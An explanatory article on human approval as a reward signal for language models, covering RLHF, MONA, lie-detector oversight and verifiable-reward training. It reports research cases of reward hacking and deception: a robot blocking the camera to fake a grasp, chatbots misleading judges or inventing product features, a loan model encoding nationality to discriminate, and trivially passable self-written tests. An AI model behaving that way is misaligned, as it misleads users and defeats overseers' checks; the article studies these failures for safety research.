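# The limits of human approval as a training and evaluation signal for language models

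## How human approval is turned into a score

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers to a prompt and draws one of them. Researchers who train the model with rewards call this probability distribution a *policy*, and training shifts it towards answers that receive higher rewards. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for the reward, so developers often use human approval instead. Human approval covers any signal in which a person's favourable judgement of an output counts as success, such as a choice between two answers, a rating, a vote or an acceptance of finished work.

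The best-known way to train on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer builds a second model that predicts human judgements, then trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one of several stages that follow a model's initial training on web text. It comes between an earlier stage, which teaches the model to answer questions by imitating good examples, and a newer one, which rewards answers that a procedure can check. Lambert says RLHF mostly affects style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capabilities.

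### From comparisons to a reward model

The method took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues worked with video games and simulated robots. They wanted to train agents on goals that are easy to recognise but hard to specify. Training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so having a person score everything an agent did was impractical. Instead, they showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to the choices and trained the agent on it. OpenAI's own account of the project, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that about 900 such judgements taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The judging took less than an hour, while the agent practised for about 70 hours. The researchers also spent two hours writing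 a reward formula for the same trick by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to text, with labellers picking the best of four continuations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the recipe that became standard, which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt in a set of about 33,000. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The team used these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a language model altered to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. In the last step, the model being trained answered prompts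 from another set of about 31,000, the reward model scored each answer without a person reading it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

The comparisons record only wins and losses, and the policy needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden strength p, greater than zero, and assumes that a judge picks answer A over answer B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If each strength is written as e^r, where r is the answer's score, the probability becomes

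P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^r(A) gives the right-hand form, which depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the gap is 0.5, e^−0.5 is about 0.607 and 1 / 1.607 is about 0.62, so judges should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 62% of the time. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding 100 to every score does not change these percentages. A score of 3 therefore means only that judges would probably choose the answer over one with a score of 1, not that it is good, let alone correct.

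The developer fits the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This means minimising the average of −log P over all comparisons, where P is the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. If the model scores A 0.5 higher than B, the loss is 0.47 when the judge chose A and 0.97 when the judge chose B. If judges repeatedly choose B, training narrows the gap or reverses it.

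How well a reward model can fit human choices depends on the judges. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted the choices of labellers in its training data about 72% of the time and those of other labellers about 70% of the time, so it predicted a labeller's choices nearly as well as a second labeller would have. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for plain mistakes. Their model assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, because people slip at a roughly constant rate even when one option is clearly better. A comparison only ranks the answers shown, so the labeller may be picking the least bad of several wrong ones. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct.

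### The penalty for drifting

The reward model has learned from answers like those the starting model gives, and its scores for very different text deserve less trust. A policy that chases the score without restraint can end up in exactly that territory, producing text that the reward model rates highly and that nobody wants. Most RLHF implementations, as of 2026, guard against this by subtracting a penalty:

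objective = average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over the answers the policy now gives, of the natural logarithm of (probability under the policy / probability under the starting model). If the two models are identical, the result is zero. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to give some answer, the logarithm for that answer is about 2.3. With β set to 0.1, the answer loses 0.23 points of reward, so it is worth giving only if the reward model scores it highly enough to make up for the loss.

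The developer chooses β, and the choice matters a good deal. Imagine a prompt with just two possible answers, equally likely at the start, whose scores differ by 0.5. The policy that maximises the objective gives the better-scoring answer with odds of e^(0.5/β) to 1. At β = 1 that works out at 62%, the same rate at which judges prefer it. At β = 0.1 the odds are about 148 to 1, and the policy gives that answer more than 99% of the time. A mild preference among the judges has become a nearly fixed habit of the model. This is what *optimisation pressure* means: how strongly training or selection pushes the policy towards high-scoring answers. By the same route training can amplify a bias that raters share, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) argue in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. (Readers who go to the mathematics should know that the convention varies. For Lambert a larger β holds the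 model closer to its start, while Shapira and colleagues put 1/β in front of the penalty, so that a larger β means more pressure.)

Some systems skip part of this process, though they still start from human preferences. Direct Preference Optimization, a method from 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. A developer can also leave the policy unchanged, sample N answers to each prompt and return the one with the highest score. A larger N optimizes more strongly for the score.

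### Correctness, judgement and proxy

One of the simulated robots in the 2017 project was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to hold its hand in front of the object, blocking the camera's view, and people watching the clip thought it had a grip. The method was working as designed, since the evaluators approved of the behaviour and the policy was rewarded for it. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. In the same post, OpenAI concluded more generally that the algorithm performs only as well as the evaluator's sense of which behaviours look correct.

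The case separates three things that are easy to run together. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, define them for language models:

- **Actual correctness** is whether the answer is right, as far as anyone can establish it. Often that takes several experts without a time limit, which makes it too expensive to measure for every answer in training.
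- **Human judgement** is what individual people say about the answer under ordinary conditions, with limited time and attention.
- **The training proxy** is the automatic score that stands in for human judgement during training. It is usually a reward model.

Their programming experiment shows how the three can differ on a single task. A program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's unit tests (small automatic checks of its behaviour), which averaged 34 per problem. The human judges, students with Python experience, had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. There were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated the judges' habits by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. This crude proxy correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59,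 close to the 0.63 correlation between judges, while actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

A mismatch between the reward model and the judges is less dangerous than one between the judges and correctness. If a policy finds gibberish that the reward model happens to score highly, people will see the gibberish and reject it, and the developer can collect fresh comparisons and refit the reward model. When the judges themselves miss an error, they cannot flag it, and more comparisons from the same judges under the same conditions will reproduce the mismatch. In such cases the judges are responding to *apparent correctness*, the features that make an answer seem right to whoever judges it, whether or not it is right.

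### Who approves, and for what purpose

Approval comes from two groups of people. *Annotator feedback* comes from people paid to assess outputs under instructions, like the InstructGPT contractors. They have guidelines, training and someone to ask, but they did not write the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller reading only the prompt may misjudge what its writer wanted. *User feedback* comes from the people being served. Some users give it deliberately, through a thumbs up or a choice between two answers. Developers also infer it from behaviour, such as asking for another answer, closing the tab or typing something angry. Users know what they wanted but often can't easily tell whether they got it, since people commonly ask factual or technical questions because they don't know the answer.

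Developers use human approval both to train models and to rank finished ones when deciding which to release. Ouyang and colleagues used the same team of contractors for training and evaluation. Their main measure of success was how often labellers preferred one model's answers to another's, and labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. However, the instructions differed. Labellers were asked to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The team also tested the models with separate labellers and public benchmarks. Data collected for evaluation can also be used for training. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its votes serve mainly to rank models, but Wen and colleagues trained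 one of their reward models on them. When the same kind of judgement supplies both the reward and the evaluation score, an error that the judges overlook raises both, so the evaluation does not reveal it.

Instead of asking people, a developer can base the reward on a *verifiable outcome*, a result that a procedure can check without asking whether anyone likes it, such as a passed test, a matched answer or a valid proof. This is the idea behind reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert illustrates the boundary with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. No procedure can settle which poem is better, whereas a response to the question of who is president can be compared with a known answer. Many tasks fall in between, such as writing a legal memo, where a clerk can look up the citations but only a lawyer can weigh the argument.

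### What an approval rate leaves out

If judges either accept or reject each answer, their approval rate depends on how often the model is right, how often they accept its right answers, and how often they accept its wrong ones (the *false positive rate*).

approval = accuracy × share of right answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate

Suppose judges accept 90% of the right answers from each of two models, but the second model makes more mistakes and gives more convincing arguments for them.

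| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 65% |
| Right and accepted | 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% | 0.55 × 0.90 = 49.5% |
| Wrong and accepted | 0.40 × 0.40 = 16% | 0.45 × 0.65 = 29.25% |
| Approval rate | 70% | about 79% |

Model B is less accurate but scores almost nine points higher. About 37% of its accepted answers are wrong, against 23% for Model A, so someone who relies on accepted answers fares worse with Model B. Model B would still score higher with a false positive rate below 65%, as long as the rate stayed above roughly 46%.

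The formula also shows how much each kind of change raises a policy's approval during training. For Model A, one more point of accuracy adds 0.5 points of approval and one more point on the false positive rate adds 0.4, so the two are rewarded about equally. For Model B, a point of accuracy adds only 0.25, while a point on the false positive rate adds 0.45. Accuracy adds less for Model B because judges already accept most of its wrong answers, and the more wrong answers judges accept, the less approval a policy gains by being right.

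The accuracies here are made up, but the false positive rates are close to real ones. On a reading task, Wen and colleagues measured false positive rates of 41.0% before RLHF and 65.1% after it, on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

Some researchers would keep human approval as the signal but give judges more time, better instructions and help in finding errors, much as the white lines helped the people watching the robot. Others would reward outcomes that a procedure can verify and use approval only for matters of taste. A third group would add independent checks that do not depend on how the model presents its answer, whatever signal trained it.

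## The case for keeping human approval and improving it

Supporters of human approval can admit that judges sometimes accept wrong answers and still argue that much of what people want from a language model has no better measure. They can also argue that developers could improve the poor conditions under which they often collect approval.

### Goals that have no test

As with the goldfish poems, no procedure can settle whether a condolence letter is tactful or an account of a family dispute is fair. A labeller's approval of a legal citation is only evidence, because the case either exists or doesn't, whether or not anyone approves of it. But if informed people take their time reading the letter and find it tactful, it is hard to say what further fact would prove them wrong. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *EuroExec* that business advice has no single perfect answer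 but does have a professional standard, and that practitioners "can recognize when it is met".

This argument supports using a person's considered view, which a quick click on a thumbs-up button captures badly. It therefore gives developers a reason to improve human judging as well as to keep it.

Human approval also applies to a large share of what people ask for. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted the customer prompts behind InstructGPT in 2022, about 72% asked the model to write something new, brainstorm, chat or rewrite a text. Only 8% asked it to classify something, extract information or answer a question from a supplied passage, which are the easiest tasks to mark automatically. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion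 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The team also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of standard language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a common baseline model 73% of the time, compared with 30% for the FLAN model and 27% for the T0 model. Approval was again both the reward and the test, but TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, provided some separate evidence on accuracy. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on it about twice as often as GPT-3.

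Human approval depends on who gives it and what they are told to reward. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained InstructGPT on the preferences of their labellers, who were following the researchers' instructions on prompts from OpenAI's customers, and they do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. The researchers suspected that this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. A defender of approval would point out that developers can rewrite such an instruction.

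### More time, sources and expertise

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons why people misjudge answers: too little time, missing information, lack of expertise and cognitive biases. A developer can reduce the first three by spending more money.

The effect on training could be large. In the earlier example, Model B won more approval than the more accurate Model A because judges accepted more of its wrong answers. Suppose more time let the judges cut their false positive rate to 20% for both models while still accepting 90% of right answers. Approval would then be 62% for A and 58.5% for B, so the more accurate model would win. The incentive to improve accuracy would also be stronger, even with imperfect judges, because an extra point of accuracy would add 0.70 points of approval for Model B instead of 0.25.

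A judge with access to sources can check an answer against them instead of taking it on trust. In some InstructGPT tasks, such as summarising, the prompt included the source text. On tasks like these, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Access to the source can't fully explain the improvement, because InstructGPT also did better on TruthfulQA, where it had no passage to work from.

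Arnal and colleagues at the company Sovrano AI tried expert judgement on a large scale. They recruited 47 people with experience in European business, who wrote 413 questions based on cases they knew. Six models answered each question, and two experts independently graded all six answers, which took each expert about five hours per question. The experts scored general qualities such as reasoning, marked a checklist and ranked the answers. For 33 of the questions, the question's writer also wrote an answer, which other experts graded without knowing its source. They ranked it above every model's answer 74% of the time.

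The size of that gap should be interpreted carefully, because the researchers kept only questions on which an automated test model did poorly. The experts also disagreed a good deal. The correlation between two experts' rankings of the same answers was 0.34 on Kendall's tau, a measure that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, they put a given pair of answers in the same order about 67% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed slightly more often, though on different and probably easier comparisons. Averages were much steadier, and about 100 questions were enough to separate each model from the next in the ranking. Averaging evens out the experts' disagreements but does not remove a mistake that most of them share.

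### Feedback after the consequences

Even an expert with plenty of time may have to guess how a piece of advice will turn out. Liang and colleagues argue that this guess is a weak point because the model's answer influences it. For example, a chatbot that makes a television sound better than it is raises the buyer's expectations, and with them the rating the buyer gives the chatbot. They propose asking for the rating after the buyer knows how the purchase turned out.

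Their mathematics separates two ways of valuing a conversation:

- Foresight value is the average benefit over the outcomes that the person expects after talking to the model.
- Hindsight value is the average benefit over outcomes that a simulator generates without relying on what the model told the person.

A model can raise a rating given before the outcome is known by creating false hope, but it can raise a rating given afterward only by leading the person to a better decision. Liang and colleagues prove that, for an evaluator who chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, feedback gets closer to the ideal the further ahead the evaluator can see, with the possible error shrinking by a constant factor with each step. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rewards the evaluator can't see can still total about 1.1 after 20 steps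 but only 0.05 after 50.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised a customer who was choosing between three products. Only the chatbot could see the products' features. The customer needed a particular feature, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and could buy one product or nothing. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $1,600 when a $1,000 product would have been enough scored 0.625.

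A larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations, so no person supplied the training feedback. With immediate feedback, one chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Its satisfaction score was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customer's real benefit was −0.71. When the feedback came after the simulated outcome, satisfaction fell to 0.41 and benefit rose to 0.18. Benefit was still 0.12 when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself.

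The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with the help of finished models. The participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
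| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row would have given a developer no reason to prefer the better model. This supports the method, but the setting was favourable because a program could check whether a television has 8K resolution, so a developer could have rewarded it directly. A person's judgement would add more where the outcome itself needs judging, such as whether a course was worth taking. Such outcomes are also harder to simulate, and Liang and colleagues accept that long chains of consequences will need more elaborate methods.

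### A lie detector for the labeller

Another way to help labellers is to warn them when an answer may be deceptive. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested a method called SOLiD, which works as follows:

1. The developer collects answers already marked as truthful or deceptive, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart from the activity inside the model's network.
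2. The classifier screens new answers during preference labelling.
3. An expensive, reliable labeller judges the answers it flags, and a cheap labeller judges the rest.
4. The developer uses the resulting preferences for RLHF as usual.

The researchers simulated both labellers with fixed scores: 2 for a lie that the detector missed, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a lie that it caught. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a missed lie beats a truthful answer 73% of the time and a caught lie does so 12% of the time. They set the detector to catch 99% of lies in the labelling data. After training, 34% of the answers from a 1-billion-parameter model were deceptive and escaped detection, compared with 14% for a 405-billion-parameter model.

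The trend with size is encouraging, although 14% is still one answer in seven. A cheaper version that rejects every flagged answer, instead of sending it to an expensive labeller, did about as well. The rate of false alarms depended heavily on the detector's training data. When the detector was trained on the same kind of conversations as the labelling data and caught 90% of lies, it flagged fewer than 3% of truthful answers for all but the smallest models. When it was trained on a different dataset, it flagged more than 30% for models in the Qwen family. Each false alarm wastes an expert's time in the original method and counts against an honest answer in the cheaper one.

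The test was also simpler than ordinary labelling, because every comparison paired a truthful answer with a deceptive one. In practice, labellers often compare two honest answers, one or both of which are mistaken. A detector trained to recognise deception will probably help little when the model is wrong because it lacks knowledge.

### Approving the steps

Under *process supervision*, people supply or approve the individual steps of the work, rather than judging only a finished answer or its result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared this with rewarding results on grade-school mathematics. A model trained only on whether its final answers were correct got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and one trained to imitate solutions written by people got 22.3% wrong. The models differed more in their reasoning. Among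 solutions with the right final answer, 19.8% of the first model's contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the second's.

The researchers also had people use a reference solution to mark the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and trained a reward model on these marks. When this reward model picked the best of many solutions from the second model, the share with a faulty step fell to 3.5%. But a reward model trained only on final answers reduced it to 4.4%, and the human raters disagreed too much for such a small difference to be meaningful. Lightman and colleagues studied step-by-step feedback further in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023).

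In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end also strengthens the earlier steps that led to it, so a model can learn steps that each look fine but together earn a reward they shouldn't. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what the designers wanted. To prevent it, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). The model is "myopic" because training reinforces each step only for its own reward, while the overseer looks ahead and approves steps that seem useful for the rest of the task.

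Ordinary training: reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval of this step

In one experiment, a model handled loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a second language model penalised any mention of nationality. It then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's finances 70% of the time and their nationality every time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore match at most about 70% of the decisions.

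Under ordinary training, the model scored above that ceiling and almost never triggered the penalty. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, then to use that difference in tone when deciding. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model had the same rewards and penalties, but its rewriting step was not trained on the reward for the decision. It reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and swapping nationalities made no difference. It did not gain the extra score above the ceiling, up to 30 percentage points, that a model could get only by discriminating.

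Accepting less measured reward can even improve a model's work. In another experiment, a model wrote its own tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model rated whether the tests were correct but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. The MONA model scored lower than the ordinarily trained model on its own tests, but higher on good tests it had not seen.

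Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on results. They had a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and used its reward as the approval for the rewriting step. The hidden signals about nationality came back. They conclude, contrary to Liang and colleagues, that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer and not on what happens afterwards. In Liang and colleagues' shopping task, the outcome was a sound measure of the customer's interests and the customer's expectations were easy to manipulate, while in the loan task the outcome rewarded discrimination. Hindsight looks better when the outcome is a more reliable guide than the judge's forecast, and MONA looks better when the outcome is less reliable.

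### Plans the overseer does not understand

The main objection to MONA is that an overseer can approve only what the overseer understands. Farquhar and colleagues admit this and give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took the move for a blunder and later called it brilliant. Such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

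In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) put the objection to Lindner, one of MONA's creators. Lindner replied that judging an idea is easier than having it, and that he has "a way easier time evaluating research proposals" than coming up with them. A model trained on his approval could therefore become a better researcher than he is. He expects such models to go well beyond human ability in some areas, without matching everything that training on results might achieve. Farquhar and colleagues prove a modest version of the claim. Suppose the overseer's approval of a step correctly reflects how well the overseer would do from there. A model that always takes the best-rated step will then score at least as well as the overseer, because the overseer's own next step is always among the model's options.

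Filan was more worried about an overseer who can tell that a plan will bring good results but not that it does so by bad means. An overseer who doesn't foresee the payoff from a harmful scheme has no reason to reward its first step, and one who sees the whole scheme will reject it. Lindner thought such partial understanding unlikely when people imagine the future for themselves, but he agreed that it could happen if they relied on a prediction market.

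There is little evidence yet on how much performance MONA loses with realistic overseers. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, ran a small pilot in a grid world where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. Under ideal approval, computed from the desired behaviour, the agent did the task properly 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced this with approval learned from examples, the best agent never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, which may explain much of the loss.

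MONA also does not help when the deception fits into a single answer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. They recommend combining MONA with methods that help people judge individual answers. They do not recommend using MONA on the systems of 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and correct.

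## The case for rewarding verifiable outcomes

A program that learns from wins and losses can find a move like Move 37 without anyone seeing its merit beforehand, because the result of the game determines the reward. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the best-known textbook on reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that language models should learn from results in the same way.

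### The ceiling on prejudged rewards

Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", where an expert rates an action, or picks the best of several, without seeing the results. They write that this usually leads to "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the system cannot discover strategies that its rater undervalues.

Suppose a model that tutors language students can offer two study plans, and the one that looks odd to teachers produces better exam results. If the model is rewarded according to teachers' ratings, it learns to stop offering the better plan, and more training strengthens that habit. Rewarding it for exam results instead would teach it to offer the better plan, even if no teacher understood why the plan worked.

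How far agents trained on human preferences can improve depends on what their judges can recognise, and, as Lindner argued, judges can often recognise good work that they could not have produced. Silver and Sutton therefore overstate the case when they say that such agents "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". Their argument works better for ideas that can be judged only by their results, such as a new material or a long-term strategy.

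They would replace prejudgement with "grounded" rewards, which come from an action's effects. A health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it tasted good, which should help more than an expert's opinion of the recipe. Liang and colleagues' hindsight ratings rest on the same idea. The category is very broad, though. The essay's list of possible signals includes profit, sales and likes, and a like is a form of human approval. RLVR uses only rewards that a procedure can check.

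Optimising hard for any single measurement can go badly wrong, as in the standard example of an imagined AI that makes as many paperclips as possible at the expense of everything else. Silver and Sutton answer that users could keep adjusting the goal. A neural network would choose and combine measurements to suit each request. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps, then correct the mix over time based on the user's satisfaction. Training would optimise user feedback at the top level and grounded signals below it. If people showed concern about the paperclips, the reward could change before production used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this to how people revise the targets they set one another when someone games those targets, and they admit that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

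This answer makes human approval the deciding signal again. The approval is better informed, since users can see what has happened to their fitness, but it works only if they notice a problem while they can still correct it. The essay concedes that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act alone for long periods. One contributor to *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, expects such fixes to work in most of the situations a system has met and to fail in more extreme ones.

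### How RLVR works

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes preference training as teaching taste against a learned judge, and RLVR as teaching judgement against a program. A widely used algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
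3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The advantage also takes into account how much the rewards vary within the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 2 of 8 answers pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each pass is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, about 0.433. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation gives each pass an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure an advantage of about −0.58. The advantages of the two passes add up to the same size as those of the six failures.

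| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success on a hard question and strongly discourages a rare failure on an easy one. If all eight answers in a group pass, or all eight fail, there is no difference in reward to learn from. A model that solves a question 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 92% of groups.

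RLVR is therefore not limited by what a judge can recognise, but it still depends on the policy sometimes getting the answer right. Verma, who trained models on one or a few graphics processors, titles one chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". Silver and Sutton are more hopeful, and a policy that improves over many rounds may start to solve questions it could not solve at first.

GRPO also limits the size of each update. With a 20% limit, for example, it stops raising the probability of a passing answer once that probability is 20% higher than when the policy generated the answer. Like RLHF, it can subtract a KL penalty for drifting from a reference model. It uses the group's average reward as its baseline, which takes less memory than training a second large network to predict the reward, as the older Proximal Policy Optimization usually does.

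### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known early demonstration was *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. The researchers took a model trained on web pages and e-books and applied GRPO directly, without first teaching it to imitate human solutions, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would restrict what the model tried. A program compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with known answers, and its code had to pass a set of test cases. The only other reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format.

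They avoided learned reward models for these tasks, whether for scoring final answers or individual steps. In their experience, a policy in large-scale training finds ways to exploit such a model. Retraining it to keep up would also take a lot of computing power and complicate the process.

The first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number. When the researchers took the most common of several answers to each question, the score rose to 86.7%. Both results beat the average human contestant. The model also began to write much longer answers, rechecking its work and trying other approaches. The researchers gave it no examples of this behavior during reinforcement learning, but they acknowledge that its original training data included many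 answers written by OpenAI's models and a good deal of reasoning text.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, and the model did less well at writing and general questions. To make DeepSeek-R1, the team added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, a reward for keeping to one language, and more training on reasoning and general tasks. The language reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but the researchers kept it because people prefer readable text.

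They did use learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 comparisons made by another language model, DeepSeek-V3, as a stand-in for human preferences. The team used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 before the final stage | Finished R1 |
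|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (known answers) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming tests) | 50.0 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preference) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (preference) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The mathematics score was already high before the final stage, which mostly raised the preference scores. This is consistent with verifiable rewards teaching reasoning and preferences shaping the rest. The gain on ArenaHard needs some caution because DeepSeek-V3 had made its comparisons using that benchmark's own prompt format, so the reward and the test were again measuring much the same kind of judgement.

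### Why an automatic check is attractive

R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers. Judging them by hand would take nearly 890,000 hours at ten minutes each, the time limit Wen and colleagues gave their judges. RLHF instead uses a reward model to predict human judgments. With RLVR, the developer can run the real check on every answer, so there is no such prediction for the policy to exploit.

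The saving depends on how long a task takes to evaluate. Guo and colleagues made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning for software engineering because evaluations were slow, and R1 improved little over DeepSeek-V3 in that area.

A deterministic check also gives the same answer the same verdict every time, whereas InstructGPT's labellers often disagreed with one another. A program that compares a number with an answer key ignores how confident or polished the explanation is. Ignoring style also has a drawback, as R1-Zero's unreadable answers show. If a check accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, the share it accepts equals the model's accuracy, so each extra percentage point of accuracy adds a full point of reward, more than it would with imperfect judges.

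People still make judgements in RLVR, but mostly before training starts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that human influence remains in the known answer or test suite attached to each task. An answer key can therefore only cover questions that somebody has already answered, and training penalises the model for correct answers where the key is wrong.

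### Proofs that a machine can check

Formal proofs need no answer key. Once mathematicians have written a statement in a language such as Lean, a program can check any proposed proof of it, even if nobody knew beforehand whether the statement was true. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof showed in 2024 that a system could learn from such checks. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

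By late 2026, machine-checked proofs had reached major open problems. On October 26, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture is about how waves focus. A wave can focus very sharply, but only briefly, so its focusing at a typical moment should be far weaker than in the worst case. Yang Liang (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, writes that human mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019 and that OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. OpenAI obtained the proof on October 18, had a Lean version the next day and published both.

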